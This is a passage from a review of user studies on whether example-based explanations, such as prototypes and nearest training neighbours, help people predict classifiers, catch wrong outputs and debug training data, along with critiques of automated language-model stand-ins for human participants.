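Hase and Bansal's experiment met all these conditions. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and trained them on the procedure. Some worked with a model that classified film reviews, and others with one that used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten students returned for a second test with a different dataset and explanation method. The experiment produced 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

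In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with their correct labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw up to 32 inputs, each with its correct label, the model's output, and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for each altered version, then repeated the task with explanations of the original outputs. Half of the alterations changed the model's output.

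The researchers compared four kinds of explanation and a combination of all four:

- **LIME** approximates the model around one input with a weighted sum of a few features.
- **Anchor** gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- **Decision boundary** shows a series of edits that would change the output.
- **Prototype** shows the most similar stored example, the model's score for the predicted class and up to six features that contributed to the match.

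Before seeing explanations, participants predicted about 70% of outputs correctly in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test. The table shows the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
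| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| All four combined | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

The only statistically significant change in the table is the gain from prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032). The interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or large. In the forward test, the effect of prototypes could be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 7 (p = .566). The intervals are wide because each combination of dataset and method had only about four tests. The significant result could also be a fluke. If no explanation had any effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be about 40%.

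Prototypes may really have helped in one test but not the other. Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations might work only when people can see them beside the input. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some said this was difficult.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the examples, because participants also saw feature scores. One review said that a film "pretty much sucks" but had a funny moment or two, and the model classified it as positive. The explanation showed a similarly lukewarm stored review and marked "but" and "funny" as important to the match. The altered review kept both words, and the model still classified it as positive. Five of six answers were right with the prototype or LIME explanation, compared with three of six without explanations.

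Another item had a prototype but no marked words, because no feature score was high enough to display. Hase and Bansal found it unclear why that prototype was the closest match or what would change the output. No method improved accuracy on this item. Two items are too few to show that the marked words were what helped users, but they fit the earlier problem of the cat and the tiger, where a user can see that two examples match but not which shared property matters.

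The prototypes also came from a model that classifies inputs by comparing them with those prototypes. If a separate program finds the nearest neighbour for an ordinary network, that example might help users less, because the network never compared the input with it. To isolate the benefit of examples, a test would need to show users the same examples with and without feature scores, for both kinds of model.

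### Rules and examples in insulin advice

Examples did worse when van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared them with explicit rules. They invented a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual, based on factors such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and temperature. The participants did not have diabetes and imagined themselves as patients.

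To illustrate the two kinds of explanation, the researchers describe a day when the temperature is 8 °C and the system advises a lower dose. The rule-based explanation is that the system advises a lower dose below 10 °C and would have advised a normal dose above 30 °C. The example-based explanation is that a lower dose was right yesterday, when it was 7 °C, and a normal dose was right two months ago, when it was 31 °C. A user who sees only these two examples can't tell where between 8 °C and 31 °C the advice changes.

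In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations, with rules, examples or no explanation. They then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations, without explanations, and named the factor that decided the advice in each. In the second experiment, another 45 people chose the dose themselves with the system's help, after feedback had shown them that its advice was sometimes wrong. The table compares each kind of explanation with no explanation.

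| Measure | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the decisive factor | Better | No significant difference |
| Predicting the advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling that they understood | Higher | No significant difference |
| Following the advice | More often | More often |
| Choosing the correct dose | No significant difference | No significant difference |

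Examples therefore persuaded people without measurably improving their understanding. They seemed more persuasive than rules, but the difference was not significant (p = .068). The system was right in only two thirds of the situations in the second experiment, so persuasion was not necessarily good.

The failure to improve prediction is only limited evidence that examples don't help. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The system in the first experiment also never gave wrong advice, so participants could use common sense instead of knowledge of the system. Those without explanations named the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Van der Waa and colleagues add that people may need more than 18 situations to work out a threshold from examples. A real system would be harder to learn than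 this one, which followed a few fixed rules and came with explanations the researchers had written.

### Many examples with a clear contrast

People did much better with examples in experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. An image network contains many feature maps, each responding to certain patterns, such as stripes or parts of an object. Participants saw photographs that made one feature map respond very strongly and others that made it respond very weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would produce the stronger response.

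Participants who saw real photographs as reference images were right 92% of the time. Accuracy was 82% with artificial images designed to produce extreme responses, and close to the 50% expected from guessing without any reference images. Participants with real photographs were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than laypeople.

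In a second experiment, people who saw only one photograph that produced a strong response were right 73% of the time. People tended to do better when they saw nine such photographs instead of one, and when they also saw photographs that produced weak responses. This is probably because a larger set of photographs has fewer properties in common, and the contrasting photographs rule out some of those.

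These are among the best results for examples in any prediction test, but the task was unusually easy. The new photographs also came from the extremes, because the researchers wanted to see how well people could do at best. Only 10 people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. Participants predicted one internal response, while a classifier's output depends on many. The reference photographs came from a separate collection set aside for checking the network, so they were not training examples.

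A system should probably show several contrasting examples instead of the single closest match. This is still a guess when it comes to predicting a model's overall behavior, though it fits Bhatt and colleagues' report that a diverse set of influential examples helped people more than other selections did.

### Felt and measured understanding

Examples often make people feel that they understand a system. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program tries to recognise what people draw. When it failed to recognise a drawing, some users saw normative explanations, which are training drawings of the object they had been asked to draw. Others saw comparative explanations, which are training drawings of other objects that look similar to the user's drawing.

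Users who saw normative examples felt that they understood the program better and thought it more capable, even though it had just failed. Comparative examples did not always improve users' opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the program's limits. If someone draws an avocado and sees that the program rates it as similar to several pears, the program looks worse, but the user may have learned more about it. The study compared what users felt and thought, so it can't show which kind of example would help them predict the next mistake.

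Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured participants' opinions and performance. They gave each of 286 people one of seven kinds of explanation or none. Participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about short stories with suggestions from a virtual assistant, which was wrong on five of the questions. The case-based explanation showed three similar stories with their answers.

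On a 30-question survey with a maximum score of 210, people gave case-based explanations an average of 172, significantly higher than the 145 for probability scores. No explanation averaged 158. Accuracy on the questions did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The survey included the statement "I could have applied the agent's reasoning to new problems", but the experiment never tested whether people could. The researchers had also written the explanations by hand, so there was no trained model to understand.

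In studies that measure both, people's sense of understanding a model often has little connection to their actual understanding. In van der Waa and colleagues' first experiment, felt understanding had a correlation of −0.007 with success at predicting the advice and a non-significant 0.19 with naming the decisive factor. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. Prototypes got the lowest average rating on the income data, even though they had the only significant gain in the counterfactual test across both datasets. These results don't rule out a small connection, but ratings would be a poor way to choose an explanation method.

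A newer experiment suggests the connection might be stronger when explanations are fully correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify line charts. A highlighted region supposedly marked the part of the chart that decided the output. It overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People's ratings of their understanding tracked their accuracy only in the 100% group. In practice, users don't know whether the explanations they see are fully correct.

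Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the AI's outputs well above chance, and some of those described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. These explanations were highlights, not training examples, but the finding matters for any simulation test. A person can learn to predict a model through a shortcut that works on the test items but may fail on other inputs.

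### From predicting a model to making decisions

Most users want to make good decisions with an AI's help, not predict its outputs. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that classified whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The explanations either showed four meals the AI had identified as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

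In the prediction experiment, 183 people guessed the AI's answers for 24 meals. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the decision experiment, a separate group of 102 people judged the fat content themselves. They got 46% right without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations.

When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredients. When it was right, the scores were 78% and 81%, which is not a significant difference. In one error, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. That kind of mistake is easy to notice when four photographs of fries appear beside a plate of churros.

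People's preferences reversed between the experiments. In the prediction task, 62% said they would rather use the AI that showed examples. In the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though its explanations left people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention, because someone predicting an AI has to study its explanations, while someone making a decision can glance at the recommendation and move on. They also asked 11 people to make the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred examples, as in the prediction task, and ten found examples easier to understand. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

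This is good evidence that neither a tie in a prediction test nor users' preferences settle which explanation is better for decisions. It is weaker evidence about whether examples help people predict a model. The prediction experiment had no group without explanations, and participants could see each meal's true fat content. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would answer correctly would have scored 75%, well above the 64% participants scored. The researchers also designed the example photographs to reflect the simulated AI's mistakes. A real search for similar training images might not reveal an error so clearly.

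### Newer tests and language-model stand-ins

Recent studies that show people examples mostly do not measure how well they can predict the model. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* had 98 people judge whether a model's outputs were correct. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) showed participants loan applications beside the three most similar training cases and the AI's predictions for those cases, and asked them to make loan decisions. *ProDG* (2026) tested artificially generated prototypes and found that people matched explanations to photographs better than chance. This result shows that the prototypes resembled the right photographs, but it does not show whether people could predict the model.

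Much of the recent work on prediction replaces human participants with language models, which are cheaper and can be tested far more times. Pruthi and colleagues proposed an early version, partly because human studies with 16 or 32 learning examples are too small to detect most differences. They trained "student" models on hundreds or thousands of examples to imitate a "teacher" model. The students were given explanations during training but not during the test.

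The result depends on how the student uses the explanations. In one experiment, human experts labeled 600 film reviews and highlighted the passages that justified their labels. A student trained without the highlights imitated the experts with 75.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when training pushed the student to focus on the highlighted words, but it was 75.2% when the student instead had to predict the highlights as a second task. Human readers may use explanations differently from either of these students.

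Newer systems use a general-purpose language model as the stand-in and give it the explanations as text. *ConSim* (2025) divides the test into three phases. The language model first receives a description of the task and sometimes a global explanation. It then receives examples with the classifier's outputs and sometimes local explanations. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without any explanations.

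*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that stand-ins can score well without relying much on the explanations. On several datasets, they scored above 0.7 with only a task description and the class names, before seeing any examples or outputs from the classifier. The test items were balanced so that the classifier was right on half of them, which means that always giving the correct label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a stand-in had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts were hard for both.

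Adding explanations changed few predictions, and very different explanations could have the same effect. For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another offered "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it, but the average score was 0.712 with either method. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the stand-in to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

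Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" keeps the stand-in from solving the task directly, but explanations can then score well just by revealing the hidden names. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that linked "Class 0" to the word "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real method. They recommend including an empty explanation like this as a check, testing more of the classifier's mistakes, and using several different stand-ins. Their stand-ins had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might behave differently.

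The choice of stand-in can reverse a result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested language models' explanations of their own behaviour on five stand-ins, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8. The original explanations did not help any of the stand-ins. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weaker stand-ins but made the stronger ones less accurate than they were with the transcript alone. These explanations were confident and specific but often wrong.

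*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) examines whether language models standing in for human users resemble them, by giving both the same test before and after they see a model's own explanations. Those explanations are verbal, and the other 2026 studies of stand-ins test highlights, concepts or written reasons. None of these studies tests training examples as the explanation.

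Training examples would probably be especially prone to leaking hidden class names. A surgeon's biography labelled "Class 0" reveals the class name as clearly as the word "surgeon" does, whether or not the biography influenced the classifier. An automated test of example-based explanations should therefore compare the selected training examples with the same number of randomly chosen ones from the same classes, labelled in the same way. The test would show that the selection method helped only if the selected examples improved predictions more than the random ones did.

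## Whether examples help users tell correct outputs from wrong ones

Someone who can predict how a model will label a photograph may still not know whether the label is right. To test whether people can tell, researchers show them an input and the model's output, then ask them to accept or reject the output or to give their own final answer. Training examples helped people in some of these experiments and hurt them in others. The results conflict partly because of how the experiments score people's answers.

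### Two rates behind one score

A person's accuracy at accepting and rejecting outputs combines two rates:

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r

Here p is the share of the model's outputs that are correct, a is the share of correct outputs the person accepts, and r is the share of wrong outputs the person rejects. A person who overrelies on the model has a low r.

A sceptical user might accept 85% of correct outputs and reject 50% of wrong ones, while a trusting user might accept 95% and reject 35%.

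| Share of outputs that are correct | Sceptical user's accuracy | Trusting user's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 83% |
| One third | 62% | 55% |

The trusting user does better whenever more than 60% of the outputs are correct. An explanation that only makes people more trusting can therefore look helpful in an experiment with few wrong outputs and harmful in one with many. To see whether examples help people tell correct outputs from wrong ones, we need both rates.

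### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 320 laypeople on the outputs of ResNet-34, an image network that labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Half judged ImageNet photographs, and half judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. For each photograph, they saw the model's label and confidence score and decided whether the label was right. Some groups also saw a heat map, and one group saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class.

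Before each question, all participants also saw a definition of the label and three training photographs that the model had confidently and correctly placed in that class. The control group therefore saw examples too, and the experiment measured the effect of adding the nearest examples to these.

The model labeled a third of the test photographs correctly and another third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the model mislabel them.

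| Shown with the label and confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map from GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map from Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or the heat map that ignores the classifier. They also did better than people shown only confidence scores, but that difference is not listed as significant. On dog breeds, people shown neighbours did significantly worse than those shown only confidence scores. No group did well on the dogs, since rejecting every label would have scored about 67%.

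Neighbouring examples helped people judge labels for everyday objects when the examples made a mistake visible. For instance, the model labelled one bird, a bee-eater, as a lorikeet, but the three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Neighbouring examples also helped people accept correct labels on difficult photographs. When vegetation partly hid some African hunting dogs, close-ups of the same species confirmed the label.

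To spot a wrong output using examples, people must see how the examples differ from the input, which most laypeople can't do for similar breeds. On the adversarial dog photographs, the neighbouring training examples often came from a breed that looked almost identical to the true one, and people tended to agree with the wrong label.

On natural dog photographs, however, people shown neighbours did best. Their accuracy was 82.9% after Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results by how often each kind of photograph occurs in practice. A simple rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 50% scored 81.1%, and the groups shown heat maps or only confidence scores scored lower than the rule.

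The weighting explains part of this reversal. The model labels about 71% of natural dog photographs correctly with high confidence, so an explanation that makes people more trusting will raise their score. But neighbours also led by 2.7 points on natural photographs when the researchers averaged over equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. The adversarial images were therefore probably the main reason for the poor overall result on dogs.

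Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw nearest neighbours got 76.7% right, and the five who saw GradCAM heat maps got 68.0%. This suggests that knowing how heat maps work doesn't remove the gap, but the groups were tiny and neither saw confidence scores alone.

### Marking the parts that match

In the 2021 experiment, a separate search found the neighbours after the network had chosen a label. A follow-up by Nguyen and colleagues in 2022 tested neighbours that had decided the label, using the 20-neighbour vote described earlier. It also tested two new classifiers that compare parts of images. They work in three steps:

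1. Find the 50 training images whose overall embeddings are closest to the photograph's.
2. Divide the images into patches and rank the 50 candidates again, using only the five patch pairs that match best.
3. Let the top 20 vote on the label.

The user sees up to five images from the winning class, with boxes around the patches that matched. The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each method on each of two tasks. Half of the labels they judged were wrong. The table shows the results for bird species, using the better of the two part-matching classifiers.

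| Explanation | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 41% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96% | 33% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours with matching parts marked | 86% | 53% | 69.7% |

Showing people similar training examples without any markings made them more trusting but no more accurate. When the matching parts were marked, people became less trusting and rejected many more wrong labels, but also a few more correct ones.

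Each row of the table uses a different classifier with different mistakes, so the explanations may not be the only cause of the differences in accuracy. The cleanest comparison is between people who saw images with boxes and people who saw the same images, from the same classifier, without them. Accuracy was 65.7% without the boxes, four points lower than with them, so the boxes themselves seem to have helped.

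Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious when a box marked an uninformative patch of background. The part-matching classifiers also chose more varied images, which gave people more chances to notice a difference. In one case, both the plain vote and the part-matching classifier misidentified a bird's species. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw the marked parts rejected it.

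On ImageNet photographs, the group without explanations did best, scoring 81.6%. Users shown plain neighbours scored 75.8%, and users of the two part-matching classifiers scored 78.9% and 77.2%. Hiding the boxes made no significant difference. These scores seem to contradict the 2021 result, in which users shown neighbours did best on ImageNet.

How the neighbours were chosen may explain the difference. A neighbour vote can only give a wrong label if many training images with that label lie close to the photograph, so its mistakes tend to come with convincing examples. An ordinary network can call a bee-eater a lorikeet even if no lorikeet in the training data looks much like it, and users can then spot the mistake by looking at the nearest lorikeets. If this is right, examples that decided an output may be worse at revealing errors than examples found afterwards by a separate search.

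### Handwritten digits

Studies of the twin systems described earlier found that examples can make a model's errors look less wrong. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments with 349 people in total. Participants judged how correctly the network had labelled handwritten digits. In both experiments, people who also saw similar training digits rated wrong labels as more correct than people who did not. If the network reads a 9 as a 4, seeing several 4s that look like it makes the mistake easier to excuse. Once the error rate rose above about 4%, people also trusted the network less as it made more errors.

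Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) report the same pattern in a series of experiments in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*. People who saw examples still recognised the errors as errors but rated them as less wrong, and examples did not change how people perceived correct labels. The same research group ran these experiments, so they are not independent confirmation.

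Such a shift does little harm as long as people can read the digits and still recognise the errors. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, therefore repeated the task with 96 English speakers, using both ordinary digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script the participants couldn't read. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every digit with its name. Every label came with three neighbours, and 43% of the labels were wrong.

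| Measure | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels identified as correct | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average correctness rating for wrong labels (1–5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average helpfulness rating for examples beside wrong labels (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The first two rows leave out answers in the middle of the scale. Among the remaining answers, people accepted wrong labels on Kannada digits more often than they rejected them. They spent about as long on mislabelled Kannada digits as on mislabelled familiar ones, and rated the examples as fairly helpful even though they missed most of the errors.

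The experiment had no group without examples, so it can't show whether the neighbours helped, did nothing or made things worse. It does show that three neighbours are not enough to make up for unfamiliarity with a subject. Ford and Keane suggest that novices need to learn how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one. Three close matches to the input show very little of that variation.

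### Unlabelled examples after a first guess

Some people would have given the model's answer anyway, so agreeing with it doesn't always mean relying on it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, dealt with this by asking 274 people to identify birds before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Participants had a reference picture of each species. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 test photographs, about as accurate as the participants were on their own.

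Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a heat map, the two nearest training photographs, or those two photographs with heat maps on them. The training photographs had no labels, so people had to work out which species each one showed.

This design measures two kinds of reliance. One is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right. The other is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. The table gives averages across participants.

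| Explanation | Accuracy before → after | Switched to a correct suggestion | Kept a correct answer against a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% → 66.9% | 41% | 89% |
| Heat map | 61.4% → 65.5% | 33% | 84% |
| Two examples | 58.1% → 65.4% | 49% | 79% |
| Examples with heat maps | 57.8% → 63.4% | 50% | 73% |

People who saw examples moved towards the AI's suggestion more often, whether it was right or wrong. These effects cancelled out, so accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points both with examples and with no explanation. Casolin and colleagues conclude that no kind of explanation improved reliance, and that the two kinds with examples made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

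The same examples did seem to help participants predict the AI's suggestions for four new photographs. But neighbouring examples can reveal the answer in a prediction task, which may be why they looked useful there and not in the decision task.

### Showing where the model was wrong before

Examples worked much better in an experiment that also showed users the model's mistakes on those examples. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while making decisions. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed someone's profession from a short biography. For each new case, the example-based explanation showed the two most similar training examples, with the model's prediction and the true label for each.

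Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases with the AI's predictions, eight with examples and eight with scores for individual features or highlighted words. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 62.5% of them.

| Condition | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with AI and feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
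| People with AI and two examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People clearly did better than both the AI and themselves working alone only when they had examples. The gain over working alone was significant for professions (p = .04) but not quite for income (p = .07). People were doing more than copying the true label of the nearest neighbour, which would have given about 60% to 63% accuracy.

The difference between the two kinds of explanation was largest when the AI was wrong. Adding up Chen and colleagues' counts for both tasks gives 78 such decisions for each kind. With feature scores, people had been right in 31 of them when working alone but in only 16 after seeing the AI's prediction. With examples, the number fell only from 38 to 34. The counts also show what people had seen when they resisted a wrong prediction:

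| Model's predictions for the two examples | Decisions where the AI was wrong | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 9 |

Seeing that the model had been wrong about both examples was a strong warning, and most people noticed it. The warning was also reliable here, since it never appeared in the 130 decisions where the model's new prediction was correct. Without it, people resisted only about a quarter of the wrong predictions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning that the model does badly on similar cases.

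People also learned from the content of the examples. One participant rejected a prediction of "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, and two similar biographies of professors did too. Highlighted words, by contrast, sometimes stopped people from reading the whole text, and one participant complained that the highlights made them think less.

People's preferences were again a poor predictor of which explanations they did better with. Eleven people preferred feature scores and ten preferred examples, but seven of those eleven did better with examples.

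Chen and colleagues had a small sample and call their statistics exploratory. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so it shows that examples led to less overreliance than feature scores did, but not that they led to less than predictions alone would. Thinking aloud probably made participants study the examples more carefully than they would at work. Most participants also had experience with machine learning, so they may have found it easier than other users to interpret a wrong prediction on a similar case.

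The warning also depends on the model making mistakes on its training data. Large neural networks often label nearly all their training examples correctly, and two neighbours from that data would then almost never reveal a mistake. A developer could avoid this by taking the examples from labelled data that the model hadn't trained on. These would no longer be training examples, but they would show more accurately how often the model fails on similar cases.

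### Larger experiments that disagree

Wang and Yin (2021) ran two much larger experiments for *Are Explanations Helpful?*. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. For each of 32 questions, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final one. They saw either no explanation or one of four kinds: nearest neighbours, how important each feature was overall, how much each feature contributed to this prediction, or what change would alter the prediction.

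Chen and colleagues summarise Wang and Yin's result as showing that examples improve appropriate reliance less than feature-based explanations do. They found the opposite themselves, and they attribute the difference to how Wang and Yin chose the examples. People always saw two examples that the model had classified correctly, one from the class it predicted for the new case and one from the other class. They therefore couldn't learn from the examples that the model failed on similar cases. Choosing one example from each class may also have meant that the examples weren't very similar to the new case.

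Wang and Yin emphasise users' knowledge of the subject. In their pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests, and the effects of explanations differed greatly between the two tasks.

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps, examples (nearest neighbours) and a list of concepts that the network had detected. Its 501 participants did a mushroom-picking task, where accepting a wrong label could be fatal in real life. Examples improved decisions the most, but the effect varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong label or to trust a correct one. According to Casolin and colleagues, neighbours helped people only to identify wrong advice.

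*Of Deadly Skullcaps and Amethyst Deceivers* (Hinterreiter, Humer and colleagues, 2023) looks back on this mushroom study and two related ones, one of them held at a science and art festival. It concludes that visual explanations can help users trust more appropriately and make better decisions. That view is more optimistic than the bird and dog experiments support.

The results of the HIVE study, which tested prototype networks as well as heat maps, fall in between. Its participants rated how similar the matched images were, and Chen and colleagues report that prototypes led to less overreliance than feature-based explanations did. The ratings may have contributed, because they force people to examine each match before deciding. Even so, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong outputs convincing. The number of images may also be a problem, since Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence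 in their 2022 follow-up that people find explanations with ten or more images, like ProtoPNet's, hard to interpret.

### What could reconcile the results

Sample size is the easiest explanation to test, but it explains little of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues had only 26 participants, so the true benefit could be much smaller than ten percentage points. But Wang and Yin and the mushroom researchers each had hundreds of participants, and they still disagreed about whether neighbours beat feature-based explanations. The tasks or the examples must account for at least some of that difference.

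Whether people saw the true labels together with the model's predictions seems to explain the results better. Seeing both lets people notice the model's earlier mistakes, and the counts from Chen and colleagues show that people act on them. In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, which showed no labels, examples made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Examples also did badly in Wang and Yin's experiment, which left out every example the model got wrong. However, none of these experiments showed two groups the same neighbours with and without this information, so the labels are the most plausible explanation but not an established one.

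Examples that disagree with the AI's output can also mislead people. Casolin and colleagues report that such examples were particularly deceptive in a bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues. People may have used agreement as a simple test of whether to trust the AI. This test works only if the examples disagree much more often when the AI is wrong, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study.

Taking neighbours only from the predicted class removes this kind of disagreement but can also hide evidence of an error. The bird vote in the 2022 follow-up showed only such neighbours, and people who saw them rejected only a third of the wrong labels. But the 2021 experiment also used only neighbours from the predicted class, and they gave its best ImageNet results. So the restriction isn't always harmful, at least when people can see that the neighbours don't match.

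Whether users can see this depends on how well they know the subject. Neighbours helped with everyday objects in 2021 tests but not with dog breeds overall, and people missed far more errors with Kannada digits than with familiar ones. The meal experiment described earlier also fits, since most people can tell churros from sweet potato fries. Two results don't fit, because plain neighbours did worse than no explanation on everyday objects in 2022 tests and helped with mushrooms, which most people can't identify. People may have been able to see the differences between the mushroom images without expertise. If so, the benefit depends on whether people can see the difference in a particular case, which would also explain why it varied so much between mushrooms.

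In both bird experiments, plain or unlabelled neighbours made people more willing to accept the model's answer. Whether that raises or lowers their accuracy depends on how often the model is right. A company testing a model that is right 95% of the time could easily find that neighbours improve decisions, even if they make users worse at catching the 5% of outputs that are wrong. For a medical system, those missed errors could matter more than average accuracy.

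Doctors might get more from neighbours than laypeople do, because they know enough to judge whether two scans are similar in a way that matters. The clinical evidence discussed here is thin. Casolin and colleagues cite a study by Du and colleagues that compared examples with feature-based explanations in a clinical setting and found no significant difference in how often people accepted the system's recommendations. The two kinds of explanation may have worked equally well, or they may have led people to accept different recommendations at similar overall rates. A useful clinical trial would report acceptance separately for correct and wrong recommendations, and include a group that sees the recommendation with no explanation.

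## Whether examples help developers find faults

Unlike most users, a developer can respond to a wrong output by changing the training data and retraining the model, so an example that contributed to the mistake may show what needs fixing. This works well for finding randomly wrong labels, but there is much less evidence that it works for faults the developer doesn't already suspect.

### From a wrong output back to the data

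Debugging with influential examples usually goes like this:

1. Pick an output that looks wrong and rank the training examples by their influence on its loss.
2. Inspect the top of the list. The examples whose removal would lower the loss are the ones that pushed the model towards the mistake.
3. Correct labels, delete bad items or collect more data.
4. Retrain, then check the original output and the model's accuracy on everything else.

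Koh and Liang tried the first two steps on a fault they had created. Their model used 127 features to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 children who had not returned, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test data.

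They then picked one misclassified child at random and ranked the training patients by their influence on the prediction. The four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The three who had returned pushed the model towards the mistake, and the fourth pushed against it. Reading the model's coefficients, the usual method for such a model, would not have singled out the problem, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

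The fault in this model is that 20 children are missing from the training data, so a ranking of that data can't include them. Correcting labels would not repair the model, since the four children in the data all have the right label. A developer would have to notice those four at the top of the ranking, wonder why there were so few, and look for more. Koh and Liang already knew what was wrong, so they showed that the ranking contains a strong clue, but not that a developer would understand it.

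### Finding wrong labels

A developer can look for wrong labels without starting from an output, by scoring each training example's influence on its own loss, known as self-influence. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) explains that a low score suggests other examples have similar features and labels, which makes the example more trustworthy. A high score means the model fits the example mostly because it was in the training data.

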